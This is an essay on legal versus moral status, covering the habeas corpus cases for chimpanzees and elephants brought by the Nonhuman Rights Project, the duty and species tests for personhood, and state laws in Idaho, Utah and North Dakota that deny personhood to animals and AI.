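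John Finnis ties legal status to moral status more closely than most legal theorists do. In the passage about *Dred Scott* that Kurki quotes, he takes from the Romans the idea that "law is for the sake of persons", so he wants judges to start from a just account of who persons are. He also accuses American judges of a double standard over the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees "any person" the equal protection of the laws. They accept corporations as persons under the Constitution, although some of the amendment's references to persons cannot apply to corporations. Yet in *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion ruling, the Supreme Court treated the same kind of mismatch as a reason to exclude the unborn.

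On Finnis's view, moral facts have authority over legal classifications. If he is right, we can infer a being's moral status from its legal status only after checking that lawmakers classified it correctly, which requires already knowing its moral status. He thinks the judges got it wrong in the cases he discusses. His view therefore supports less deference to existing law than most others do. It also rules out law as the ground of moral status, because he holds that persons come first and law exists for them.

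The principle also does not settle who counts as a person. Kurki finds a somewhat similar argument in the Philosophers' Brief, which a group of philosophers wrote to support an American lawsuit on behalf of two chimpanzees. They argued that certain animals are persons, and assumed that this gave the courts a reason to recognise them as such. Kurki also thinks Finnis may hold that *only* persons should be legal persons. Even if that view is correct, showing that nobody can wrong a being that is not a person would take a further argument.

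### Law as evidence

A more modest defence is that law records what a society has concluded after long reflection. Many people have shaped most legal rules, opponents have challenged them in court and in parliament, and people have had to live with the results. A rule that has lasted for centuries may therefore deserve more trust than one person's intuition about elephants. The border argument does not refute this, because two doctors can disagree about the same patient and each opinion may still be evidence of the patient's condition.

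The value of a legal classification as evidence of moral status depends first on what lawmakers were trying to decide, and in matters of personhood they have often been deciding something else. Taney wanted to protect the mails, and the drafters of company statutes wanted to encourage trade. When legislators decline to make animals persons, they may be worried about who would represent the animals in court and have no settled view about whether animals matter. Chesterman writes that the expansion of personhood "reflects evolving moral sentiment, not ontological discovery". If he is right, the law at any given time shows roughly what the politically powerful felt when they last changed it.

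It also matters who took part in making the law. Howard argued in support of his case that enslaved people had no voice in government and no role in making the law. But their exclusion is a reason to distrust the law as evidence of their moral status. Lawmakers who profit from a classification are likely to err in their own favour, and the people who might have corrected them had no say. Animals cannot take part in lawmaking at all, although humans can lobby for them.

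There is a further problem of feedback. Hiebaum observes that most people to some extent adapt their beliefs about how things should be to the way things are, including the law. If public opinion agrees with a legal classification partly because people grew up with it, that agreement is not a second, independent piece of evidence. (He adds that a smaller number of people do the opposite, and take an established practice as a sign that something is wrong with it.)

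The best legal evidence about moral status comes from laws meant to prevent suffering. Argentina's cruelty statute makes it a crime to cause animals unnecessary suffering, and the constitution of Buenos Aires requires the city to prevent cruelty. The judges in *Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* noted that Argentine jurists disagree about whether animals are subjects of rights, but said that nobody any longer questions the need to outlaw their suffering. Anyone who treats law as society's considered judgment has to count these laws as well as the law of persons, and they are a point in favour of the moral status of Sandra, the orangutan in the case.

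So this defence supports limited deference to the law. A long-standing law, made by people who considered the right question, gives some reason to hesitate before disagreeing with it. But the law is still not what gives a being moral status. If every legislature agreed that elephants matter, that would be a good reason to believe it, but elephants would matter because of whatever had persuaded the legislators.

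### Law as a settlement

The best reason for deferring to law in practice is that people who disagree about animals and foetuses still have to share farms, hospitals and courts. A public rule settles what they may do while they disagree, and it protects them from whoever feels most strongly. A keeper who is convinced that the Colorado elephants are miserable therefore has a reason not to secretly remove them from the zoo, and a judge who agrees with her has a reason to apply the statute as it stands. Hiebaum thinks it implausible that most legal systems already contain principles granting personhood to animals or ecosystems. Even if they do, he says, those principles are not clear and uncontroversial enough to leave the matter to judges rather than politically accountable legislators.

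People can defer to a settlement in what they do and still believe it is wrong. They need a settlement because they disagree, so accepting one can't require the losing side to change its mind. People who had no part in the settlement also have less reason to defer to it. Virginia's slave laws were a settlement among white men, and few people would now say that Amy had a duty to respect it.

Hiebaum considers whether the law could create moral status through a moral duty to obey it. If parliament makes a river a legal person and citizens are morally bound to comply, they acquire new moral duties concerning the river. He replies that this kind of moral status would vary between legal systems and over time, whereas moral status is supposed to be general and stable. The reply rests partly on a definition, and a historian might object that morality does vary in this way. Hiebaum answers that the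 historian is describing what people believe about moral status. People in a moral argument are asking what they *should* believe, and they can criticise their own society's conventions.

A simpler answer is to distinguish duties towards something from duties regarding it. Citizens may owe compliance with the river statute to one another rather than to the river. Similarly, drivers have a moral duty to stop at a red light, but they do not owe that duty to the light.

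Law can, however, change the facts on which moral status depends. Hiebaum gives the example of a national or cultural group that would have remained only a set of individuals without legal institutions. If such a group has moral status in its own right, law has helped to create something with moral status. He is less sure what to say about animals. Those who think law makes no difference to animals' moral status have to show either that relationships are irrelevant to it, or that law merely reflects the basic relationships between human beings and animals. He doubts that anyone can show the second, because it is hard to tell whether law causes these lasting relationships or results from them.

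Because Sandra, an orangutan, was property, one zoo could sell her to another, and her daughter could end up in a wildlife park in China. The experts in Buenos Aires later reported that she found it hard to get on with other orangutans and had become strongly attached to people. On a relational theory, her dependence on people might affect what they owe her. That effect would come from her dependence, not her legal status, and she was just as dependent after Liberatori recognised her as a subject of rights.

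### Valid law and unjust law

Legal positivists have a particular reason not to infer moral status from legal status, because they separate a law's validity from its moral merits. This separation lets a critic say that a rule is the law and is also unjust. An abolitionist in 1859 wanted to say both that Virginia law made an enslaved woman named Amy property and that this wronged her. If legal status settled moral status, the fact that she was legally property would imply that she had not been wronged.

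On Kurki's account, positivists treat who should be a legal person as mainly a moral and political question. They can allow exceptions where a constitution commits the state to justice and equality, since a judge may then have a legal reason to decide that those principles, correctly understood, cover some animals. Without such a commitment, the judge can still describe the law accurately and say that it ought to change. Hiebaum quotes an example from 2000, when the Kerala High Court in India acknowledged that the law denied animals rights and called this "an anachronism which must necessarily change". He takes the remark to be a political statement that did not change the legal position of animals in Kerala.

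## The duty test in the ape and elephant cases

The Nonhuman Rights Project has spent more than a decade filing habeas corpus petitions in American courts for captive chimpanzees and elephants. No court there has yet released an animal in response. In several of these cases, the judges relied on the duty test, under which only a being that can bear legal duties can be a legal person.

### Why habeas corpus

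If a habeas petition looks sound, a judge orders whoever is holding the prisoner to justify the detention, and if they cannot, the prisoner goes free. The procedure can be used against private people as well as officials. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting in the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), describes how English and American judges used it to free enslaved people from slaveholders, and wives and children from abusive husbands and fathers. Enslaved people won their freedom this way although the law treated them as property, so an elephant's status as property did not seem to automatically rule out habeas relief.

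Habeas corpus also avoided a problem that had defeated earlier animal cases, the lack of a statute plainly allowing animals to sue. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* describes a lawyer who sued in the name of all the world's whales and dolphins to challenge the US Navy's sonar. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that if Congress had wanted animals to be able to sue, it would have said so plainly. Habeas corpus began as common law, which judges made and can develop without a legislature. Because it protects liberty, the organisation could build its cases on expert evidence that chimpanzees and elephants are autonomous, meaning that they direct their own behaviour rather than merely react.

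### Tommy's case

The leading statement of the duty test is the New York Appellate Division's *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014). The case concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville, New York. The trial judge declined even to order the owners to justify keeping him, and five appeal judges upheld that decision.

The organisation conceded that the owners were not breaking any law on keeping wild animals. It said the laws themselves were inadequate, and asked the court to enlarge the common-law meaning of "person". The judges found no case in which an animal had counted as a person for habeas corpus, but they accepted that this did not end the matter, because the procedure had grown over time. Their argument then went roughly like this:

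1. Only a legal person can use habeas corpus.
2. Legal persons have duties as well as rights.
3. Society grants rights in exchange for its members' agreement, express or implied, to accept responsibilities.
4. A chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties, accept social responsibilities or answer in law for its actions.
5. It is therefore inappropriate to give a chimpanzee legal rights such as the right to liberty.
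6. So a chimpanzee is not a person who can use habeas corpus.

For step 2 the judges cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, Gray, Salmond and a series of earlier cases. They said companies pass because they bear duties in exchange for their rights. Step 3 is a version of social contract theory, which the judges took largely from two articles by the law professor Richard Cupp.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Step 2 describes existing legal persons, and even if they all have duties, it doesn't follow that judges should never recognize a new one without any. "Inappropriate" in step 5 is a judgment about what the law ought to be, and only the idea of an exchange supports it.

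The court did not deny that Tommy has moral status. It listed New York's laws against torturing, abandoning and starving animals, and told the organisation it could ask the legislature for further protections. Someone who accepts all six steps can still believe that a person who torments Tommy wrongs him. Some philosophers think that morality itself rests on an agreement among those able to keep it, which would weaken Tommy's claim to moral status, but the judges used the social contract only to explain legal rights.

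### "And" or "or"

Steven Wise founded the Nonhuman Rights Project and argued Tommy's case. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, he calls the court's duty requirement unprecedented, and the court's own authorities give him some support. The judges quoted Gray's formula without his remark that either rights or duties are enough, and they took Salmond's from *Black's Law Dictionary*, which prints his "or" as "and". They also cited a Pennsylvania judge who says personhood does not arise "from the humanity of the subject", which is hard to reconcile with the court's later appeal to what human beings can do.

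This is a problem for step 2, but it would not have won the case for Tommy. Even if having one right is enough to be a person, a judge still has to decide whether Tommy has a right or should be given one, and a judge who accepts step 3 will say no, so it would have been better to challenge the contract.

In 2015 a New York trial judge ordered Stony Brook University to justify keeping two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, she then ruled against the chimpanzees solely because *Lavery* bound her. A second attempt for Tommy, together with a chimpanzee called Kiko, failed on appeal in 2017, and in 2018 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, declined to hear it. The court did agree to accept the Philosophers' Brief, by Kristin Andrews and her colleagues, in a one-line order, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. ex rel. Tommy v. Lavery* (2018).

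It examined the conceptions of personhood on which the lower courts had relied, and argued that the judges had misunderstood social contract theory. The contract is supposed to explain how people become citizens with duties to one another. Only persons can make such a contract, so they must already be persons before they enter it. Gary Comstock, one of the co-authors, returned to the subject in a later Michigan case with Peter Singer and Adam Lerner. Justice Elizabeth Welch reports in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026) that they said no classical contract theorist had derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. Locke and Rousseau thought that individuals have natural rights before there is any government, and that governments exist to protect those rights.

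This is a convincing correction of the history, but the judges could still defend the duty test. Locke's natural rights are moral rights, and a judge could say that the test concerns only the legal rights that a state grants to those who accept its rules. That narrower position does not depend on Locke, but it has to explain why the state grants such rights to babies, who cannot accept its rules.

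### The infants objection

Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with his colleagues' refusal to hear the 2018 appeal, but wrote a separate opinion attacking the duty test. Even if animals cannot bear duties, he wrote, the same is true of infants and comatose adults, yet "no one would suppose that it is improper" to seek habeas corpus for one's own baby or for a parent with dementia. Fahey also thought the question went beyond definitions, calling it "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2022).

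Set out formally, the objection is short:

1. If the duty test is correct, every legal person is able to bear legal duties.
2. Newborn infants are not able to bear legal duties.
3. Newborn infants are legal persons.
4. Therefore the duty test is not correct.

If the argument works, legal personhood does not require the ability to bear duties. Tommy might still fail some other condition for personhood.

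Nobody in these cases denies premise 3. Premise 2 needs more care, because a baby who inherits property can owe tax on it. But that duty asks nothing of the baby, only that the law assign the debt to her and that somebody pay it out of her money. The *Lavery* judges were thinking of something more demanding, the ability to accept responsibilities and answer for what one does. A defender of the test can choose either meaning but has to apply the same one to babies and chimpanzees. The choice makes a large difference:

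| What the test requires | Newborn child | Adult with a profound lifelong disability | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer for its own actions now | No | No | No |
| Can do so now, or will later | Normally yes | No | No |
| Can owe duties that a guardian carries out | Yes | Yes | Yes, if lawmakers arrange it |
| Belongs to a kind whose members can normally answer for their actions | Yes | Yes | No |

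Many people first reply that a baby will grow up to have duties, whereas Tommy never will, and that the law has good reason to treat childhood as a stage in a whole life. If past ability counts too, the reply also covers Fahey's parent with dementia. It does not cover people who have never been able to bear duties and never will be, or a baby with a fatal illness. It may also cover foetuses, which *Byrn* excluded. And people do not usually get the rights that go with a capacity just because they will have it later. A ten-year-old cannot vote, for example. The reply therefore keeps animals outside the law of persons, but it also leaves out some human beings whom every court treats as persons.

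The reply from guardianship accounts better for human beings who cannot understand duties. A guardian can pay their debts and keep their contracts, so they can have duties without understanding them. But a trustee could do the same for a chimpanzee. New York already allows people to set up trusts for pets, and the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Habeas Corpus* argued that this statute had made those animals persons. Suppose the legislature taxed such a trust and made the tax the animal's own debt. If this duty would be a fiction because the trustee would do all the work, then a baby's duties are fictions too, because the parents do all the work for the baby.

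(Wilson, in his 2022 dissent, tries to show that animals can be responsible in their own right. He mentions dogs that guard livestock and an elephant that could trample her keepers but knows not to hurt them. This is less persuasive. Gentleness and training are not legal accountability, and nobody would prosecute the elephant if she changed her mind.)

The New York Appellate Division replied differently in a footnote. It acknowledged that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but said that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". This covers every human being and no animals, as the judges wanted. But it judges the chimpanzee Tommy by his own abilities and a baby by those of other people. The idea of an exchange does not explain the difference, since the baby has not agreed to anything. Wilson points out that social contract theory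 does not allow some members of a species to bind the others without their consent. Perhaps being human matters for another reason, but then that reason excludes Tommy, and the duty test only helps to identify the group whose members qualify.

A contract theorist could say instead that the people making the contract would insist on protecting infants, because they love their children and were once infants themselves. This is probably close to the real reason the law protects babies. Wilson similarly writes that we grant rights to children and disabled people "simply because we, as a society, want to". But the people making the contract could also agree to protect chimpanzees, and then having rights would no longer depend on being able to bear duties oneself.

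So the objection succeeds against the duty test as *Lavery* first states it. The versions that protect all human beings either also include animals or depend on membership of the human species. Four years after Fahey's opinion, New York's highest court relied less on the duty test.

### Happy

Happy, an Asian elephant, had spent about 45 years at the Bronx Zoo. One companion died after a fight with other elephants and another fell ill, and the zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because the two were hostile to each other. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted a judge to move her to a sanctuary. The group argued that denying her liberty merely because of her species contradicted the common law's commitment to equality (Wills, 2022, *Case Commentary*).

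The New York Court of Appeals rejected the petition by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", so intelligence and autonomy cannot qualify an animal for it. The judges brought up duties only later, saying that legal personhood is "often connected" with the ability to take on duties, which animals can do "neither individually nor collectively". They added that companies bear duties but still cannot use habeas corpus, because nobody can hold them in custody.

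In the same opinion, the majority wrote that no one disputed that elephants are intelligent and deserve "proper care and compassion". It added that animals are sentient and not the equivalent of things under the law, and that the law requires people to treat them "with dignity and respect". The five judges in the majority refused to call Happy a person but described her much as one would describe a moral patient. They left the ethical debate to others, so the decision is not a ruling on moral status, but it would be odd to cite it as evidence that she has none. The decision also fits badly with the old division of everything into persons and things, since the majority put animals in neither group.

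Wilson thought the question was whether an elephant's captivity could ever be so cruel that a judge should be able to examine it, not whether Happy was a person. He began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from central Africa whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson wrote that Happy, unlike Benga, is not human, and he agreed that humans should have greater rights. He thought a court should weigh the value of confinement to the animal, its captor and society against the value of release.

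Wilson also argued that the majority had confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them. People can confer rights on elephants even though elephants cannot confer rights on people. Federal law makes it a crime to capture or kill a bald eagle without a permit, and Wilson inferred that eagles have a right not to be captured, although no one expects anything of them in return. Under an interest theory of rights, that inference depends on whether the law exists for the eagles' sake or for the public's. His broader point, that a right requires a duty in someone else but not necessarily in its holder, follows from Hohfeld's account of claim-rights.

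Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, put more emphasis on Happy's capacity for self-determination. Reason quotes her remark that "a gilded cage is still a cage". The majority replied that neither dissenter had offered a workable standard. Elephants apparently qualified and ants did not, but it was unclear whether dogs, pigs or chickens did. This was a fair criticism. Rivera had not defined autonomy, according to the majority, and Wilson's approach would leave a lot to whichever judge heard the case.

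### Later rulings

The Colorado Supreme Court had little need for the duty test when it ruled on the five Cheyenne Mountain elephants in January 2025. It mentioned a 2019 Connecticut decision against elephants that rested partly on their inability to bear duties, but it based its own decision on the word "person" in the state's habeas statute. The court said the statute excludes animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be". Christopher Berry, who runs the Nonhuman Rights Project, objects in Reason to how final this sounds, and asks what would happen if someone discovered a species more complex than ours at the bottom of the ocean.

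Later that year the Los Angeles Zoo moved its last two elephants, Billy and Tina, to Tulsa. The Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026) reports that a petition for them failed because the court held that habeas corpus in California applies only to humans.

The duty test returned in Michigan. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025), three judges unanimously rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. They relied on Blackstone, who had traced human ownership of animals to the book of Genesis, and on Hobbes, who thought it impossible to make a covenant with beasts because they do not understand our speech. Habeas corpus, the judges said, began as the king's right to know why anyone had locked up one of his subjects, and animals are not members of the political community. (Neither were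 the foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, whose habeas petitions American courts have heard.)

The Michigan judges also answered the comparison with slavery better than the New York judges, whose majority in *Breheny* had only called it "odious". They said that slavery was an atrocity because the law allowed people to treat *persons* as property, and that the cases freeing enslaved people corrected a failure to honour human personhood rather than extending it to anything new. Like Taney, they noted that the Constitution had called enslaved people persons. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the old cases settle the matter for chimpanzees. But it is a realist's argument, since it assumes that enslaved people were persons whatever the law of property said. If so, Michigan law's treatment of chimpanzees as property cannot show that they are not persons, and the judges had to rely on the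 social contract and the lack of any precedent.

The judges wrote little about moral status in their opinion. The passage from Genesis comes closest, because a God-given dominion over animals sounds like a view about how people may treat them, but the judges offered it as an account of what lawyers once thought. On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, without endorsing the lower court's reasoning. Only Welch dissented. She thought the contract argument "must, of course, fail", because it would exclude human beings who cannot make decisions for themselves, and she doubted that an eighteenth-century jurist's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She did not say that chimpanzees are persons, only that the court should have heard the case. On 6 August the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026). WKAR's *MI Supreme Court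 denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) notes that courts rarely grant such requests, and that the organisation also had a case pending in Pennsylvania.

The most important open case is in Hawaii, where the organisation is acting for Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. It lost in 2024 and again on appeal in January 2026. Townhall's *Animal Rights Activists Ask Court to Treat Elephants Like Humans* (2026) reports that the courts ruled against it on the grounds that elephants are not persons and that Hawaii's habeas statute has replaced the common-law procedure. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, the state's highest court heard the case on 9 November 2026. Reports from that week mention no decision. This was the third state high court to hear arguments in such a case, after New York's and Colorado's.

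Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a slippery slope and said the court would need "some sort of reasonable parameters". Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, adds that she asked about octopuses, reptiles and insects. Her colleague Todd Eddins asked whether people could lawfully imprison the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien from the cartoon *The Flintstones*. The duty test and Colorado's reading of its statute usually lead to the same result, but they would differ for an alien who could understand and obey the law. He would pass the duty test, but under Colorado's reading he would have no more access to habeas corpus than an elephant.

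### Cecilia

A court in Mendoza, Argentina, has granted a chimpanzee the habeas relief that American courts refuse. On 3 November 2016 it ordered Cecilia moved from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil, on a petition from the association of lawyers and officials that had sued on behalf of the orangutan Sandra. Judge María Alejandra Mauricio held that great apes are subjects of rights who cannot exercise those rights themselves. Civil-law countries treat small children the same way. The infants objection hardly arises for a judge who takes this view, because the law of persons already includes those who hold rights but cannot answer for their actions.

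Mauricio addressed the moral question more fully than most of the American opinions did, since she appealed to what chimpanzees are like and the kind of life that suits them. Her ruling is still weak evidence of moral status, because it came from one trial judge in one province and the qualities that persuaded her are better evidence than the ruling itself. Foreign courts have also disagreed. Wilson also cites a Colombian court that granted a habeas petition in 2017 for a bear named Chucho, but Reason reports that Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that Chucho had no fundamental rights and could not use the procedure.

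### The case for leaving it to legislatures

Even judges who doubt the duty test can have good reasons to refuse these petitions. Habeas corpus normally ends in release, but nobody wants the elephants set loose in the Bronx or Colorado Springs. The organisation instead asks for a transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary, where the animal would still be in captivity. The New York Court of Appeals took this as an implicit admission that Happy had no legal right to liberty. Wilson answered that judges had long used habeas corpus to move children from one guardian to another. That seems right as far as it goes, since a judge who rescues a baby places her in someone else's care.

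The requirement that the detention be illegal is harder to overcome. In both *Lavery* and *Breheny*, the organisation accepted that the owners were complying with the laws on keeping animals. The Colorado trial judge said he would have dismissed the case even if the elephants had been able to bring it, because the zoo held them under laws that permit zoos to do so. Wilson replies that courts in the old cases sometimes freed people whose captivity was lawful at the time. A judge who follows those cases has to be willing to rule that confinement the legislature allows is unlawful.

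The *Breheny* majority predicted that granting the petition would disrupt farming, medical research, pet ownership and the use of service animals, and bring a flood of further petitions. Veterinary associations warned that outsiders could challenge an owner's choice of treatment for an animal. Supporters answer that each petition concerns one confinement, and that only a few species show the abilities these cases depend on. But a court's reasons have to apply to later cases, so if the reason is autonomy, someone will file a petition for another species, such as pigs, probably with decent evidence.

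These worries are relevant to what judges should do, but have very little bearing on what animals are owed. The cost of changing how people keep pigs does not show that pigs don't matter. The majority remarked that farmers routinely confine cows, pigs and chickens far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy. It meant to show how much a ruling for her might disrupt, but a reader who thinks those animals matter will see a much larger problem than Happy's confinement.

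Legislatures are better placed to deal with a change of that size. They answer to voters, and they can hear from farmers and vets, choose which species to cover, write standards for enclosures and give owners time to comply. A judge, by contrast, has to decide about one elephant on the evidence that two parties bring. New York's legislature has banned most elephant performances and most sales of ivory, and has let courts consider a pet's best interests in a divorce, all without making any animal a person.

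Liebman urges courts not to pass the question to legislatures so readily. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against recognising animals as persons, and he thinks misinformation played a large part in the debates. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, a former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court and a Harvard law professor add that developing the common law is part of a state judge's job. The strength of this argument depends on the court. New York's majority conceded that courts, not the legislature, ultimately define the scope of the common-law procedure, so it could not claim that it lacked the power to change it. Michigan's appeal judges could say that only the state's supreme court may overturn its own precedents. In Colorado the judges were interpreting a statute, which the legislature can amend to include elephants.

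## The species criterion and laws that exclude animals and AI by name

The judges who used the duty test could include babies only by pointing out that babies belong to a species whose members can normally bear duties. Making species the test would be simpler. Under the species criterion, only human beings and the organisations they set up can be legal persons, whatever their individual abilities. New York's highest court came close to this when it held that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human. Legislators in Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws that list what cannot be a person.

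### Cupp's argument from the human community

The best-known defence of the criterion comes from Richard Cupp, the law professor on whom the judges relied in the case of Tommy the chimpanzee. As Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, quotes him, a human being's personhood does not depend on an individual test of intellect. It depends on "being part of the human community", where people normally have enough moral agency to accept the law's duties along with its rights. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

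1. Legal rights belong to a system of mutual responsibility.
2. Only a community whose members can normally accept duties can keep up such a system.
3. Human beings form a community of this kind, and no other species does.
4. Anyone born into the community belongs to it, even if he can never accept a duty himself.
5. So every human being is a legal person, and no animal is.

Step 4 is Cupp's answer to the infants objection. Liebman cites a 2017 article in which Cupp says that people who cannot take part in a social contract are still persons because of their "kind".

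This is more reasonable than it may sound, because citizenship works in a similar way. A child born in Ohio to two American citizens is a citizen without taking the test immigrants must pass, and remains one even if she could never have passed it. But such a rule need not bar others from gaining the status or deny them legal protection. Immigrants can become citizens on their own merits, and noncitizens can still be victims of murder. Cupp accepts something like the second point for animals. According to Liebman, he opposes making them persons but supports laws for their welfare.

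A harder problem is which group to count. Tommy is a chimpanzee, but he is also a great ape, as are humans. Since humans outnumber all the other great apes by thousands to one, most great apes can accept legal duties. If it is enough to belong to a group whose members can normally do so, Tommy qualifies. Cupp's defenders will say that a "kind" is a species, not just any biological group. That is a fair answer, but they would then need to explain why species is the group that matters, and the share of its members who can accept duties does not explain this.

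The argument is also weak when applied to exceptional individuals. If one chimpanzee learned to talk, keep promises and pay his debts, he would have every ability that Cupp's rule treats as the normal basis of personhood. He still could not be a person under that rule, because other chimpanzees would lack those abilities.

### Dignity and equal status

Ehrett starts from human dignity instead. He wrote his paper for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, mainly to oppose personhood for AI. According to Ehrett, the founders of the United States thought that rights follow from the holder's nature. On this view, humans have a right to free speech because they speak freely by nature, and governments can violate that right but cannot abolish it because God made human nature. He thinks modern lawyers treat rights as policy choices, which made it easy to extend them to companies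 and could make it easy to extend them to software.

This argument explains why an elephant has no right to free speech, but it does less to explain why an elephant has no rights at all. Elephants by nature walk long distances and live in families, so the same reasoning might give them a right not to spend their lives in a small enclosure. To avoid that conclusion, Ehrett must add the premise that only human nature gives rise to rights. Many religious readers accept this premise because they believe that God made human beings in his own image, but it will not persuade people who do not share that belief.

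Ehrett's argument about disability does not depend on a religious premise. If judges made AI systems persons because of their scores on cognitive tests, they would imply that cognitive ability is what makes someone a person. Intelligence comes in degrees, so personhood would too, and people with intellectual disabilities would have less of it. Ehrett predicts that this would increase pressure for abortion and euthanasia. A law based on being human gives a professor and a man with severe brain damage the same status, because both are equally human.

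Defenders of animals usually answer that species is irrelevant to what an individual can suffer. A burn hurts a chimpanzee because of his own nerves and brain, and it would not hurt him more if other chimpanzees could sign contracts. The Philosophers' Brief, as quoted by Ehrett, says that species membership alone "cannot rationally be used" to decide who is a person, partly because biology offers no universal human nature on which to base rights. This is a strong objection to inferring from Tommy's species that his pain does not matter. It is weaker against a rule about legal status, since a court can tell a human being from a chimpanzee without a theory of human nature, and lawmakers may have good reason to want a rule that ignores individual ability.

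Criteria other than species can also ignore intelligence. A law based on sentience would include most people with profound intellectual disabilities, because they can suffer and enjoy things. It would exclude human beings who have permanently lost consciousness, whom the species criterion covers, and include a great many animals.

Legislators could also guarantee personhood to every human being and then admit others on separate grounds. Equal status among human beings requires the law to recognize each of them as a person, which it can do while also recognizing nonhumans. Companies are already legal persons because this is useful for trade, and few people have concluded from this that a human being must be useful for trade to be a person.

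Ehrett would reply that people learn from the law what to value. A company does not compete with anyone to be the most intelligent person, but an AI system granted personhood for its intelligence would. He has a point about the reasons lawmakers give, and it also applies to petitions that rely on elephants' autonomy. But he predicts the effect on attitudes to disability without showing that it would happen, and the worry does not extend to an animal that lawmakers recognize as a person because it can suffer.

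### Idaho, Utah and North Dakota

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of the Idaho House, introduced a bill to deny personhood to nature, AI, animals and inanimate objects. Human beings are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object, so the bill threatened rather more persons than she intended. Within a week she returned with a new version. It became the first nonpersonhood statute in the United States, and its main sentence reads "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The statute adds that this revokes nothing for any municipality, corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. (Presumably this means kinds of entity. Otherwise the owners of a company registered in 2023 would have to hope that no judge took it for an inanimate object.)

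According to Liebman's detailed account of the hearings, Nichols said that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared what personhood for animals would do to its business. She also said that campaigners were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources, and that giving animals and AI rights equal to ours would devalue our own. She conceded that nobody was attempting this in Idaho, but called the bill "proactive". When Senator Michelle Stennett asked how the bill fitted with corporate personhood, Nichols replied only that it would not interfere with it. Senator James Patrick supported the bill, saying "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count". The House passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5.

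Utah followed in 2024. Walt Brooks, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said he had laughed when a constituent suggested it, but then read about environmentalists who were using personhood as a weapon. His examples were a river in Brazil, Happy the elephant and the treatment of dairy cows. Under the Utah statute, "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. The list includes AI, land, bodies of water, plants, weather, astronomical objects and nonhuman animals. It ends with any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being, a category that includes bacteria. "Governmental entity" covers courts, agencies and the legislature itself, though a later legislature can repeal the law.

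Brooks's bill does not limit personhood to humans, although he said that it identified personhood as being human, "and that's it". The statute leaves companies off its list of exclusions, and another part of Utah's code defines "person" to include corporations.

Representative Norm Thurston made the most practical argument for the Utah bill. He said that the state already had ways to ensure humane treatment of animals, and that giving them the rights of persons would create many new problems, such as deciding who their guardians would be. Opponents spoke mainly on behalf of the Great Salt Lake, and one cited a survey in which 60 percent of Utahns supported protecting the lake through rights of nature. The bill passed comfortably. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged the law under Utah's constitution, partly on the ground that it violated the separation of powers, but that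 May a trial judge dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide.

In 2023, North Dakota's legislators considered a stricter bill that would have denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to nature, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations and governmental entities. The bill consistently applied the idea that only human beings are persons, but it would have left companies unable to own property or make contracts. It also said "animals" without "nonhuman", so a literal reading could have excluded humans too. The legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code, and the governor signed that version. Liebman does not count it as a nonpersonhood statute, because it defines a word for judges to apply and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

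### Liebman's critique

Liebman's simplest complaint is that the sponsors had their facts wrong. Nichols gave three examples of personhood being taken too far. One was an oak in Athens, Georgia, that supposedly owns itself under an 1832 deed. No court has ever ruled on it, and some people doubt that the deed existed. Another was a planned robot brothel in Houston, where Nichols said people were about to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and the city council had banned the business. The third was Sandra the orangutan, whose personhood Nichols told the committee would follow her to Florida under an agreement. Liebman knows of no such agreement.

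He also objects that the sponsors misdescribed their opponents. One Utah senator asked how to give a cow a driver's license, but campaigners for animals do not want identical rights for cows and people. They disagree among themselves about which rights animals should have.

These are good reasons to distrust the debates in Idaho and Utah. But Cupp defends much the same rule without mentioning robot brothels, so these reasons do not show that the rule is mistaken.

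Liebman also makes a more theoretical objection, similar to Kurki's discrepancy problem, that the statutes contradict the rest of the law. Utah defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or another person, yet its animal cruelty and pet trust laws already give some animals rights.

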